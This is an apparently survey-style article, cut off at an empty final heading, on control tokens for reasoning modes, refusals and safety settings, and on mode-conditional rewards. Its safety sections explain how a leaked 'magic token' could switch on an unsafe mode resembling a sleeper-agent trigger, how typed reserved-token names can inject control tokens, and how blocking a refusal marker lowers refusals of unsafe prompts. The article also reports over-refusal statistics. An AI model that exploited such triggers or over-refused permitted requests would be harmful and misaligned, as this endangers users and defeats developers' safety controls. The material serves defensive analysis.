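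Another language model, acting as judge, found reasoning in 92 to 100 percent of no-think replies from three sizes of Qwen3. But it counted any chain of thought in the visible answer, so the steps in a normal solution to a mathematics problem could count as reasoning. The prompt in the geometry example asks the model to reason step by step. The judge's published results cover only Qwen3 models, so they don't show whether an ordinary chat model would have included less reasoning in its replies.

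A cleaner test compared three models trained from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, each on 80,000 examples. One learned only from thinking examples, one only from direct answers, and the hybrid from a 5-to-4 mixture of the two. The table shows their results on MATH500.

| Training | Thinking accuracy | Thinking tokens | No-think accuracy | No-think tokens | No-think reflection words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
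| Thinking only | 86.7% | 4,341 | – | – | – |
| Direct only | – | – | 53.1% | 430 | 0 |
| Hybrid | 86.1% | 4,539 | 77.4% | 2,971 | 64,622 |

The hybrid's thinking mode was almost as good as the specialist's, but its no-think mode still reasoned, and it wrote nearly seven times as many tokens as the model trained on direct answers. This leaked reasoning defeated the purpose of the switch, though it probably also explains most of the 24-point gain in accuracy. A developer who looked only at scores would therefore think the no-think mode had improved.

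The size of the leak depends on the test. On the 2024 AIME problems, the hybrid's no-think replies contained one reflection word in total and averaged 854 tokens, compared with 583 for the direct-only model. Oddly, these harder problems produced little leakage, and the paper's main text doesn't explain why. The hybrid was also trained on fewer than half as many direct answers as the direct-only model, which could account for some of the difference between them.

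### What makes the modes separate

Wang and colleagues then varied the training data and found four changes that made no-think replies shorter:

- **More examples.** They tried 20,000 to 140,000 examples, split about evenly between the modes. With 140,000, no-think replies on MATH500 averaged 776 tokens, compared with 609 for the baseline chat model.
- **Different questions for each mode.** With 40,000 examples, no-think replies averaged 942 tokens when the two modes had separate questions, and were substantially longer when every question appeared in both. Accuracy differed by about one point.
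- **A larger share of direct answers.** This shortened no-think replies and had little effect on accuracy in either mode.
- **Thinking first, then both.** With 20,000 examples, training on thinking alone before adding the mixture cut no-think replies on MATH500 from 2,214 tokens to 870. On AIME they fell from 5,654 tokens to 1,847.

The result for separate questions is surprising because pairing ought to teach the model to use the flag. When the same question appears in both modes, only the flag indicates which answer to write. But with a fixed number of examples, separate questions give the model twice as many different problems, and that extra variety may explain the result.

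The final recommended recipe uses 140,000 examples and trains on thinking first. It goes back to paired questions because using each question only once would have made the dataset smaller. The table compares the recipe's no-think mode with ordinary mixed training on 80,000 examples and with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Test | Model | Accuracy | Tokens | Reflection words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 75.4% | 641 | 0 |
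| MATH500 | Mixed training | 63.2% | 1,086 | 5,917 |
| MATH500 | New recipe | 63.6% | 586 | 522 |
| MMLU-STEM | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 66.3% | 427 | 18 |
| MMLU-STEM | Mixed training | 81.0% | 2,014 | 24,653 |
| MMLU-STEM | New recipe | 60.6% | 957 | 4,017 |

On MATH500, the recipe nearly halved output length and removed over 90 percent of the reflection words with no loss of accuracy. The paper says the recipe maintains accuracy in general, but accuracy fell by 20 points on MMLU-STEM, a set of science and mathematics questions, where the leaked reasoning seems to have helped. The new no-think mode was also less accurate than the ordinary chat model on both tests.

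Mixed training produced 1,086 tokens per reply here and 2,971 in the earlier comparison, although both used 80,000 examples. A different starting model may explain the gap, but the paper is inconsistent about whether the earlier models started from the pretrained or the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B. Either way, the amount of leakage from a given mixture is hard to predict.

Wang and colleagues suggest that thinking examples disturb the direct mode because they produce many large updates to the weights, which dominate training and outweigh what the model learns about giving short answers. If the model learned to reason first, it would then only have to learn when to reason. The researchers say they haven't tested this explanation.

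The idea is plausible because, if the training examples were about as long as the two specialist models' replies, a 5-to-4 mixture would draw over 90 percent of its tokens from thinking examples. One could test it by giving both modes equal weight in the loss and seeing whether the leak shrinks.

### Separate weights for each mode

The same team next tried to reduce the interference by changing the model itself. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Lock Expert*, made two copies of every feed-forward part, one for each mode. Leaving out some standard scaling steps, layer $\ell$ computes

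$$u = h_\ell + \text{Attention}_\ell(h_\ell), \qquad h_{\ell+1} = u + \text{FeedForward}_\ell^{(m)}(u)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the layer's input and $m$ is the mode. The software sets $m$ from the last "/think" or "/no_think" flag in the input and keeps it fixed for the whole reply. Examples of one mode never change the other mode's copy, but both modes share the attention weights and the embeddings.

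Each token takes no more computation than before, since only one copy runs. The model has about 1.67 times as many parameters as the original, a sixth fewer than two separate models.

The team trained the model on 27,000 thinking examples and 27,000 direct answers. A much larger Qwen3 model wrote the direct answers, and the team kept only those that were correct, reasonably short and free of reflection words. The table shows no-think results on the 2024 AIME problems for models the size of Qwen3-4B.

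| Model | Accuracy | Tokens | Reflection words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released hybrid | 23.3% | 12,506 | 0.17 |
| Starting model (Instruct) | 63.3% | 9,932 | 2.06 |
| Two-phase fine-tuning | 35.3% | 8,665 | 6.01 |
| Path-Lock Expert | 44.7% | 4,101 | 0.35 |

On the 30-problem test, Path-Lock Expert's no-think mode used one-seventeenth as many reflection words as two-phase fine-tuning from the same starting model. Its replies were half as long, and its accuracy was 9.3 points higher, a gain of only about three problems. Its thinking mode scored 61.3 percent, against 60.0 for two-phase fine-tuning. On the other three tests, no-think accuracy was level or up to a point lower, though the replies were shorter. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, they shrank from 2,514 tokens to 736.

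One measure of leakage isn't enough. The released hybrid used even fewer reflection words than Path-Lock Expert but wrote three times as much. The measurements also vary between studies. The team's earlier paper reported an average of 4,636 tokens for the same released model on these problems, barely more than Path-Lock Expert.

The results for Qwen2.5-7B look even better but are harder to trust. No-think accuracy on AIME rises from 3.3 to 26.0 percent. According to the paper, Path-Lock Expert and its baselines learned from identical data, but the baseline's MATH500 figures, 63.56 percent and 593.09 tokens, exactly match those of a model in the earlier paper, which used a different dataset. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better training examples.

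Training data mattered for Qwen3-4B. When the team trained Path-Lock Expert on the earlier, easier dataset, its no-think accuracy on AIME was 14.0 percent instead of 44.7. That difference is more than three times the gain they report from the new design, so it is hard to accept the paper's suggestion that leakage is "fundamentally an architectural problem".

The separation between the two modes was also incomplete. Among the starting models already trained to follow instructions, those that reasoned more beforehand also produced more reasoning in direct-answer mode afterwards. Wang and colleagues suspect that the shared attention weights carry this tendency into the direct-answer mode.

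### Starting the reply in the right way

For some questions, thinking makes the answer worse. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* that the thinking-only version of Qwen3-30B correctly answered 18.9 percent of the short factual questions in SimpleQA, compared with 22.1 percent for the Instruct version. They argue that a long chain of thought adds loose associations and false claims, which then mislead the model.

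A few words at the start of the thinking model's reasoning worked like a control token, although nobody had trained them as one. Placing the first three or so tokens of the Instruct model's answer at the start of the thinking block, and letting the thinking model continue from there, raised accuracy to 20.7 percent and cut the median reply from 1,128 tokens to 477.

This trick needs a second model to supply the opening every time. Token-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning (ToCoRL) trains the thinking model to begin that way by itself. For each factual question $x$, the model writes some replies normally and some from a supplied opening, and another language model marks each reply right or wrong. Training then maximises

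$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{mix}}}\left[A(x,y)\,\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right], \qquad \pi_{\text{mix}} = \frac{\pi + \lambda\,\pi_{\text{prefix}}}{1+\lambda}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi$ is its current way of replying, and $\pi_{\text{prefix}}$ is the same model continuing from a supplied opening. $A(x,y)$ is the reply's reward (1 or 0) minus the average reward for that question. In the main experiment $\lambda$ is 1, so half the replies have a supplied opening.

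Suppose three of four replies with a supplied direct opening are right, but only one of four normal replies is. The average reward is 0.5, so each right reply gets a weight of 0.5 and each wrong one −0.5. The training treats every reply as if the model had written all of it, including the opening. Direct openings therefore become more likely overall, though they would become less likely if they led to more mistakes. Supplying the openings lets reinforcement learning reinforce a behaviour the model would otherwise almost never show. Correct replies earn the same reward however they begin, unlike in methods that set different rewards for each mode.

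Mao and colleagues trained on 10,000 factual questions and 10,000 mathematics problems, using ordinary GRPO for the mathematics. The table compares ToCoRL with three other ways to train on the factual questions.

| Model or training | SimpleQA | AA-Omniscience | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking model before training | 18.9% | 16.1% | 84.8% | 80.5% |
| Instruct model | 22.1% | 10.5% | 75.2% | 61.3% |
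| ToCoRL | 28.3% | 18.6% | 89.0% | 81.5% |
| GRPO | 23.6% | 16.7% | 89.5% | 81.4% |
| Penalty for long replies | 23.9% | 16.0% | 86.9% | 78.9% |
| GRPO with a written instruction | 21.1% | 14.8% | 87.8% | 80.4% |

ToCoRL raised the SimpleQA score by 9.4 points, and GRPO alone produced half of that gain. The gains on AIME come from the mathematics training, since GRPO gives almost the same scores. The written instruction to match reasoning to the difficulty of the question shortened the reasoning at first but lost its effect as training went on.

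The trained model did not simply copy the Instruct model. Its replies became much shorter over about the first 40 training steps, then longer again on hard questions. By the end, it gave an answer at once, proposed and reconsidered alternatives, and stopped when it settled on one. Openings from a much weaker model, Qwen2.5-14B, worked almost as well, with a SimpleQA score of 27.8 percent, so the gain doesn't depend on facts in those first few tokens.

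ToCoRL gives the user no switch, because the model chooses its approach based on the question. This is useful when users can't tell in advance whether thinking will help, but not when they want a quick, rough answer to a mathematics problem, since the trained model still reasons at length on such problems.

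## Tokens for refusals and safety settings

Before answering, a model can write a marker for the kind of answer it has chosen. Software can then read the marker's probability and override the choice. Researchers have built this kind of control for refusals, along with other safety switches that the developer's server sets directly. Who has access to these controls matters a great deal.

### A marker before each refusal

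Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, gave Llama 3 8B two new tokens, a refusal marker and a respond marker. They fine-tuned the model on conversations with the refusal marker in front of every refusal and the respond marker in front of every other reply. The trained model therefore starts each reply by assigning a probability to each marker. For a prompt $x$, the software writes the refusal marker if

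$$p(\text{refuse} \mid x) > T$$

The developer chooses the threshold $T$ after training and can change it at any time.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks when George Orwell wrote "The Invisible Man", a book by H. G. Wells. Suppose the refusal marker has a probability of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.1, the software writes the refusal marker and the model points out the mistake, but with a threshold of 0.5, the software writes the respond marker and the model makes up a year. If the software instead drew the marker at random according to its probability, the model would refuse the question about 30 percent of the time.

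The marker's probability only roughly predicts how often the model refuses. Jain and colleagues found an average gap of 0.27 between the predicted and actual refusal rates, or 0.23 after a standard correction. A developer therefore has to find a good threshold by trying several on test questions. This takes little compute, because the model only has to produce the first token of each reply.

The marker also doesn't guarantee that the reply will match it. As judged by another language model, the model answered the question in 29 of the 1,048 replies that began with the refusal marker and refused in 46 of the 323 that began with the respond marker.

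### Borderline questions

Most of the training refusals came from CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a model should decline because they are unsafe, are incomplete, have no definite answer, need an ability the model lacks, or treat the model as a person. CoCoNot also includes borderline questions, which resemble these requests but which the model should answer.

The test had 1,000 questions the model should refuse and 379 borderline ones it should answer. The table shows the F1 score for refusing the right questions and the share of borderline questions that the model wrongly refused. Every version was also trained on ordinary conversations.

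| Added training data | Markers | F1 | Borderline questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.644 | 1.3% |
| Refusals | None | 0.900 | 31.8% |
| Refusals | Refuse and respond | 0.914 | 32.9% |
| Refusals and borderline | None | 0.918 | 18.2% |
| Refusals and borderline | Refuse and respond | 0.940 | 13.3% |
| Refusals and borderline | One per reason, plus respond | 0.935 | 11.6% |

A model that refused every question would score 0.84 here, because most of the questions should be refused. The last column is therefore a better guide to how annoying the model would be in ordinary use. About 1,000 borderline examples, a tenth of the number of refusal examples, made a large difference to that column. The markers also helped, even without a threshold. On a Mistral model, however, they raised F1 only from 0.936 to 0.939, and wrong refusals of borderline questions rose from 12.1 to 14.5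 percent.

In another experiment, Jain and colleagues trained a model to decline questions about events too recent for it to know. After training on 2,000 such refusals, the model also declined about 15 percent of ordinary trivia questions, up from almost none. Adding 2,000 borderline examples, which were answerable questions about dated past events, prevented this.

Llama 3 70B wrote the answers to those 2,000 questions, and Jain and colleagues told it to make up information if necessary, so that it wouldn't summarise copyrighted news articles. The examples may therefore have taught the model trained on them to invent answers about past events. The refusal test wouldn't reveal this, because the judge was told to ignore accuracy.

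### A threshold for each reason

With a separate marker for each of the five reasons for refusing, a developer can make the model stricter about one kind of request without changing the rest. The software finds the most probable of the five refusal markers. If that marker belongs to a category the developer wants to adjust and its probability is above the threshold, the software writes it. Otherwise, it writes the most probable of all the markers, including the respond marker.

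Jain and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.1 for requests that treat the model as a person and for questions with no definite answer. Correct refusals rose from 85.2 to 90.1 percent for the first group and from 85.6 to 93.6 percent for the second. Wrong refusals of borderline questions barely changed, at 11.9 percent, and F1 rose from 0.935 to 0.946. With a single refusal marker at the same threshold, the model refused 22.8 percent of borderline questions. The gain from separate markers may be slightly overstated because Jain and colleagues chose the thresholds using the test questions.

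The refusal categories also overlap. A request for stock tips, for example, could count as treating the model as a person, as unsafe, or as needing live market data. Blocking the marker for requests that treat the model as a person had little effect, because the model often used another refusal marker instead.

In this design, the model predicts a marker, and a threshold set by the developer determines whether it is used. A user who could insert the respond marker would bypass the threshold, so Jain and colleagues say that users of a hosted model shouldn't have access to that marker. They tested a similar case by blocking the refusal marker on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. Refusals of unsafe prompts fell from 90.5 to 63.5 percent, and refusals of safe ones from 16.4 to 5.6 percent. The paper's text gives a reduction of about 10 percent, which matches only the safe prompts.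 The model still refused most unsafe prompts because its refusals don't depend entirely on the marker.

### One model with safe, unsafe and refusing modes

In *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training*, Si, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Qwen3-8B with a safe mode that gives lawful, constructive answers, a refusing mode, and an unsafe mode that ignores content rules. The developer's server selects a mode by placing a random string, which the paper calls a "magic token", in the system prompt. For example, the server can switch to the refusing mode if a filter flags a request as risky.

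A single stage of supervised fine-tuning teaches all three modes. The method is conditional training with a fixed text tag that has no meaning as a word. The table shows the kinds of reply the model gave in each mode, averaged over five English test sets.

| Mode selected | Safe and constructive | Unsafe | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 95.8% | 0.6% | 3.6% |
| Refusing | 11.4% | 0.0% | 88.6% |
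| Unsafe | 31.8% | 67.8% | 0.4% |

Unsafe replies in the safe mode would be the most serious kind of mode leakage. They made up 0.6 percent of replies on average and 3 percent on a set of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The unsafe mode produced safe replies partly because the tests included harmless questions.

Si and colleagues also scored replies from 0 to 100, with 0 for an unsafe reply, 50 for a refusal and 100 for a safe, constructive reply. The safe mode averaged 97.6 in English, compared with 78.3 for the original Qwen3-8B and 87.5 for the much larger DeepSeek-R1. A version trained only on the safe answers scored 93.0, so most of the improvement came from those answers. Adding a DPO stage raised that version's score to 97.6 as well, but required a second round of training.

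A classifier from Si and colleagues' own company assigned these scores. In a longer version of the paper, they tested a version of the model that also had tokens for choosing between American and Chinese content rules, and had three outside classifiers vote on replies to six test sets. The classifiers judged 97.4 percent of the safe mode's replies safe, compared with 70.8 percent for the original model.

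The paper offers a "Safety Alignment Margin" as further evidence that the modes are separate. It uses the model's scores for the first token of each reply. If $a$ is a reply's average distance from other replies of the same type, and $b$ is its average distance from replies of the nearest other type, the margin is the average over all replies of

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

The margin can range from −1 to 1. It was 0.131 for the model with three modes and 0.033 for the original. The three-mode model's margin is four or five times higher than those of the two comparison models with positive margins, and the other two have negative margins. The paper nonetheless describes it as more than ten times higher than those of most of the comparison models.

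The margin is a poor indicator of safety, since the DPO version had a margin of −0.013 and almost exactly the same safety score. Refusals also tend to begin with similar words, so replies of different types would differ at the first token anyway.

### The case for an unsafe mode

Si and colleagues keep the unsafe mode for red-teaming, in which a developer attacks its own model to find weaknesses. Red teams often use a separate model without safety training to produce harmful material for these tests. If the main model has that ability built in, the developer doesn't need to train and run a second one.

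One objection is that access to the unsafe mode then depends on keeping a string secret. Si and colleagues say the server adds the string where users can't see it, but system prompts can leak. OWASP, a software security organisation, advises developers in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control.

Si and colleagues tested what happens when the string is wrong or missing. With a random string, the English safety score fell from 97.5 to 90.8, and with no system prompt it fell to 94.0. Both are well above the original model's 78.3, so the safe training carried over to the default mode. The scores are averages, so they don't show whether the drops came from more refusals or more unsafe replies. The tests also cover only people who don't know the string.

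The paper compares its method with "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a hidden trigger appears. Si and colleagues argue that their strings differ because they are explicit instructions for secure, auditable settings. That describes the owner's intended use, and a customer who received the same model without knowing about the string could not tell it from a sleeper agent.

Their decision to withhold the model because of its unsafe mode supports the objection. They instead released TinyR1-S-8B, which has the safe and refusing modes and a new one for general assistance. The outside classifiers labeled only 62.4 percent of the general mode's replies safe, compared with 96.7 percent in the safe mode and 70.8 percent for the original Qwen3-8B. Choosing the wrong mode therefore makes a large difference even when no mode is meant to be unsafe.

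A separate red-teaming model costs more, but it can stay on internal machines. The product model then has no deliberately unsafe mode that someone could turn on with a leaked control token.

### Adding refusals one category at a time

In *MOSAIC*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) use steering tokens that can only add restrictions. They start with a chat model that already refuses dangerous requests, freeze its weights and train the tokens to make it refuse more subjects. Their five categories are addiction, alcohol, betting, horror and sex, which a service might want to restrict for children. Each category has its own set of fewer than ten vectors, and the software places the relevant sets in front of the user's request.

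Separately trained vectors interfere with each other, as the steering tokens for language and length do. With two categories active, Llama 3.1 8B refused only around 50 percent of the requests it should have refused, and with three, only 33 percent. Peng and colleagues attribute this to one category's vectors taking effect and suppressing the others, which would produce these rates.

Peng and colleagues solve this by training the vectors in combination. Five categories have 31 possible combinations, and each additional category roughly doubles that number. They therefore set a fixed number of training examples for each size of combination and divide them equally among the combinations of that size. With 500 examples for each size, for instance, each of the five single categories would get 100 and each of the ten pairs would get 50.

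The vectors must also leave other requests alone. If a request $x$ belongs to an active category, the model trains on a standard refusal. If it doesn't, the loss includes a penalty for changing the model's normal predictions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}} = D_{\text{KL}}\left(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid z_S, x)\right)$$

Here $z_S$ stands for the vectors of the active categories $S$. This is self-distillation again, but the teacher receives no instruction, so training pushes the vectors to have no effect on unrelated requests.

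The next table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. "Refused" is the share of requests in the active categories that the model correctly refused, and "over-refused" is the share of other requests that it refused by mistake.

| Method | One category: refused | Over-refused | Four categories: refused | Over-refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | 76.7% | 10.2% | 44.5% | 13.9% |
| Fine-tuning with small adapters | 99.4% | 7.3% | 98.9% | 6.1% |
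| MOSAIC, two vectors each | 99.8% | 7.1% | 100.0% | 5.9% |
| MOSAIC, five vectors each | 99.8% | 4.3% | 100.0% | 1.8% |

Fine-tuned models refused the right requests almost as reliably as MOSAIC, so MOSAIC's main advantage is fewer mistaken refusals. The written instruction worked worst, and it became less effective as the list of forbidden subjects grew. Training on more harmless requests than forbidden ones brought little further improvement.

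Peng and colleagues suggest that combining categories teaches the model a more precise boundary, which would explain why over-refusal falls with more categories active. The test may also get easier. With only the alcohol category active, the model should answer requests about addiction and betting, which are easy to confuse with requests about alcohol. With four categories active, only one related category is still permitted.

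A developer can add a category later by training its vectors while the existing ones stay fixed. Adding a third category to an initial two lowered the rate of correct refusals from 99.8 to 99.4 percent and the rate of over-refusal from 4.3 to 2.1 percent. But all these tests used requests from the same small dataset as the training examples, and Peng and colleagues report no tests with jailbreaks.

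The operator's software sets this switch, perhaps according to a user's age or country. If someone managed to remove the vectors, the original chat model would still make its usual refusals. A more likely failure is that the software activates the wrong categories, for example because a child entered an adult's age.

### Reserving a token so that users cannot type it

The tokenizer, the program that turns text into token IDs, may have a written name for each reserved token, such as the respond marker. If it searches the whole prompt for these names, a user can insert the real token by typing its name.

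Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, reports a warning from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy about attacks that use special tokens. Karpathy compares them to SQL injection, in which text typed into a form runs as a database command.

To prevent this, chat software can build the prompt from separate pieces. It inserts the reserved token by its ID and converts the user's message to tokens without checking for reserved names. Suppose the respond marker is written "[respond]" and its ID is 50,001. The model receives token 50,001 when the server selects the marker, but ordinary tokens for the brackets and the word when a user types "[respond]". Training tied the mode to the embedding of token 50,001, which the typed version never uses.

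Tokenizers have different defaults for text that contains the name of a reserved token. A copy of OpenAI's tiktoken library hosted by GeneNetwork raises an error because, according to a comment in the code, such tokens could trick a model into unwanted behaviour. A tokenizer in the documentation of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, converts the name into ordinary tokens instead.

None of this protects magic tokens like those Si and colleagues used, because a fixed text tag has no reserved ID that the server can withhold. The server could delete the exact string from messages, but it would also have to delete it from every document and web page that enters the prompt.

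The string appeared only in the system prompt during training, so the model might ignore it elsewhere. But Si and colleagues report no test of this, and a developer shouldn't rely on it. Giving each mode a reserved token would be safer on a hosted service, because a user couldn't select the mode just by knowing the token's name.

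## A reward that depends on the mode: helpful against sarcastic

Most of the tokens described so far got their meaning from example text. A token can also get its meaning from reinforcement learning, if the token determines which standard the scorer applies to the reply.

### The conditional reward objective

In a conditional reward objective, the reward $r(x,y)$ for a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ also depends on the mode $m$, so it becomes $r_m(x,y)$. Each training step draws a mode and a prompt, lets the model write a reply with the mode's token in its input, and scores the reply by that mode's standard. Training maximises

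$$\mathbb{E}_{m,x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x,m)}\left[r_m(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid x,m)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x,m)\right)\Big]$$

This is the usual objective with a KL penalty, except that the model in training, $\pi$, and the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, both take the mode as input.

If the model can treat every combination of mode and prompt separately, the objective splits into one small problem for each combination. The solution that Lambert derives for an ordinary reward then applies to each of them:

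$$\pi^*(y \mid x,m) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x,m)\, e^{r_m(x,y)/\beta}}{Z_m(x)}$$

Dividing by $Z_m(x)$, the sum of the numerator over all possible replies, makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula for one mode doesn't contain the other mode's reward, so the two rewards can rank the same replies in opposite orders.

A real network only approximates this, because its modes share weights. ChatGPT's goblins, for example, spread beyond the Nerdy mode.

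### Three replies about a spoon

For a constructed example, take the earlier question of whether a metal spoon can go in the microwave, and suppose that only three replies are possible:

- A, plain and useful: "No, metal can spark, so take it out."
- B, sarcastic and useful: "Only if you enjoy fireworks. Metal sparks, so take it out."
- C, sarcastic and useless: "Sure, if the kitchen could use some fireworks."

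The starting model gives each reply a probability of one third in both modes, and $\beta$ is 0.2. The table shows invented rewards and the probabilities calculated from them with the formula.

| Reply | Helpful reward | Sarcasm reward | Helpful mode | Sarcastic mode | Mode hidden from the model | Sarcastic mode, rewards multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 88% | 0.4% | 16% | 4.5% |
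| B | 0.6 | 1 | 12% | 62% | 72% | 91% |
| C | 0 | 0.9 | 0.6% | 38% | 12% | 4.5% |

In helpful mode, the three replies get weights of $e^5$, $e^3$ and $e^0$, or about 148, 20 and 1, so reply A has 88 percent of the total weight. In sarcastic mode, the weights are about 1, 148 and 90.

The sarcastic mode therefore gives dangerous advice more than a third of the time. The training worked as designed, because the sarcasm reward scores C almost as high as B and does not depend on whether the advice is right.

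One remedy is to multiply the two rewards in sarcastic mode. C's reward then drops to zero, and B's share rises to 91 percent. Adding the rewards works about as well in this example, giving B 93 percent, but it lets a reply make up for bad advice with a better joke. Multiplying can go wrong if scores can be negative, because two negative scores multiply to a positive one. Whatever the method, the developer has to include shared standards such as accuracy and safety in every mode's reward.

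The hidden-mode column shows what happens without a token. If both modes are equally common and the model can't tell which one applies, it does best by optimising the average of the two rewards, which is 0.5 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.45 for C. Everyone then gets the sarcastic but useful reply 72 percent of the time, and the average reward for people who wanted plain help falls from 0.95 to 0.59.

A model trained by imitation on an unlabelled mixture of the two modes' replies would give A 44 percent of the time, B 37 percent and C 19 percent, so its voice would change at random. Reinforcement learning instead favours the one reply that scores tolerably under both modes' rewards.

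### One scorer for conflicting preferences

Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict, because useful information is sometimes risky. Meta dealt with this in LLaMA 2 by training separate reward models, which makes training slower and more expensive. *InternLM2 Technical Report* (Cai, Cao et al., 2024) describes a single conditional reward model that reads a different system prompt for each kind of preference. Shanghai AI Laboratory and its partners used it to train InternLM2, a family of open chat models.

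The reward model started as a copy of the fine-tuned chat model, which could already follow instructions. It trained on up to 2.4 million pairs of replies from dialogue, article writing, poetry, summaries, code, mathematics and formatted output. If $P$ is the probability that the reward model assigns to the preferred reply winning, the main part of the loss for a pair is

$$-\left(1 - 2\max\left(0, P - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)^2 \log P$$

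The factor in front of the logarithm is 1 when the model ranks the pair wrongly, and it shrinks as the pair gets easier. At $P = 0.6$ the pair keeps 64 percent of its ordinary loss, and at $P = 0.9$ only 4 percent, so a large number of easy pairs can't dominate the training. A second term keeps every score $s$ between −5 and 5 by growing without limit near either end:

$$-0.02\left(\log(s+5) + \log(5-s)\right)$$

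Cai and colleagues then trained the chat model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that keeps each update small. They used about 200,000 queries and a KL coefficient of 0.01. The software added the system prompt for the query's domain before the reward model scored each reply.

They did this in three rounds. After each round, they looked for tricks that had earned the chat model high scores for bad replies, and built new preference pairs that showed the reward model each trick. It took between 20 and 100 pairs to largely stop each one. They also added human judgments of replies from chat models at several stages of training.

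The table compares the chat models before and after this reinforcement learning.

| Test | 7B before | 7B after | 20B before | 20B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (English, win rate) | 6.9% | 11.3% | 8.0% | 21.8% |
| MT-Bench (English, out of 10) | 7.1 | 7.7 | 7.3 | 7.9 |
| CompassArena (Chinese, win rate) | 14.1% | 28.7% | 15.2% | 31.4% |
| AlignBench (Chinese, out of 10) | 4.9 | 6.1 | 5.3 | 6.8 |
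| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 48.5% | 45.9% | 48.7% | 42.2% |

Both models scored higher on each of the first four tests, which language models judged. They scored lower on IFEval, which uses fixed rules to check things like letter case and required keywords. The report's discussion of IFEval gives only the scores from before reinforcement learning.

These gains come from the whole stage of training, so they don't show how much the conditional prompts contributed. To measure that, Cai and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter reward model with and without the prompts. The prompts raised its agreement with the preferred answers by 7.1 points on summaries, 6.5 on Reddit replies and 5.1 on mathematics. They added 1.8 and 2.5 points on two sets of helpfulness judgments, and only 0.7 on harmlessness.

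The small gain on harmlessness is surprising, because the conflict with helpfulness was a main reason for the design. Results for UltraRM, a rival reward model, show that conflict. It matched InternLM2's reward model on one set of helpfulness judgments but agreed with only 37 percent of the harmlessness judgments, below the 50 percent expected by chance. Perhaps dangerous requests are so easy to recognise that the reward model can apply the right standard without a prompt.

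The comparison isolates the effect of the prompts on the reward model's accuracy, but not on the chat model. Cai and colleagues do not report training a chat model with the unconditioned reward model, or comparing their method with separate reward models for each preference.

InternLM2 also gave users no switch, because only the reward model received the conditional prompt. The chat model received just the query. This works when the query's domain determines the standard, as with a mathematics problem, because the chat model can learn which standard goes with each kind of query. It would not work for "helpful" and "sarcastic", because both can apply to the same question.

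### Scorers that follow written criteria

Each of InternLM2's system prompts came with its own preference data, so scoring for sarcasm would have required a new dataset. More recent reward models take a scoring standard written as an ordinary sentence and can apply standards that weren't in their training data. A developer can also use a general chat model as the scorer, with written instructions for judging. Lambert's example instructions list accuracy, depth and creativity, among other qualities.

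In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter scorer that receives a written principle, a prompt and several replies. It reasons about the replies, then scores and ranks them. The researchers put together 200 principles, such as giving higher scores to an encouraging tone, and used 150 for training and 50 for testing. They trained the scorer by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for matching rankings on which four large language models had broadly agreed. Its reward fell more when it confused a very good reply with a bad one than when it swapped two similar ones.

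On the unseen principles, it ordered 81.9 percent of pairs correctly. Three ordinary reward models got between 63.0 and 71.4 percent. A version trained and tested without the principles got 67.4 percent, so the written principles added 14.5 points. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data got 62.3 percent, lower than the untrained starting model's 71.3 percent.

The test favours this scorer because it measures agreement with the same four judges that labelled the training data, though two people checked every ranking in the test. GPT-4.1 scored slightly higher, at 82.5 percent, but it was one of the four judges.

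Yu and colleagues then used the scorer to train Qwen3-8B on 2,000 prompts about safety. The only standard was a written text saying that the model should refuse harmful requests, answer safe ones, and offer gentle alternatives when it refused. The trained model refused slightly fewer safe requests and offered an alternative in more of its necessary refusals. This shows that a few sentences can define a usable reward. But the text was the same for every prompt, so the experiment doesn't test switching between standards.

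People also like replies for different reasons. On some Reddit forums, the top comment is the funniest one, while on a mathematics forum it tends to be the most correct. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, a study from NVIDIA, therefore trained a scorer to judge one principle at a time. Given a prompt, a reply and a principle such as "clarity", the scorer predicts whether the reply satisfies it, and the reward is

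$$r = \log p(\text{Yes}) - \log p(\text{No})$$

Scoring this way takes one generated token, whereas a scorer that reasons first can need thousands. A language model extracted 1.2 million principles from written comments by more than 7,000 people, and Wang and colleagues kept about 100,000 where different annotators of the same reply had made similar points.

On JudgeBench, a test mostly about correctness, the scorer got 76.3 percent when given a principle chosen for each category of question, but 70.9 percent when always given "accuracy of information". The wording of the principle therefore affects its judgments even where accuracy seems like the obvious standard.

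*AdaPRA* (2026) extends the idea to long data-science sessions. Its scorer receives a list of criteria, evaluates the model's intermediate work, and can revise the criteria. Revising the criteria may suit open-ended work, but in a mode switch it could move the scorer away from the standard the developer selected.

### Training with the mode in view

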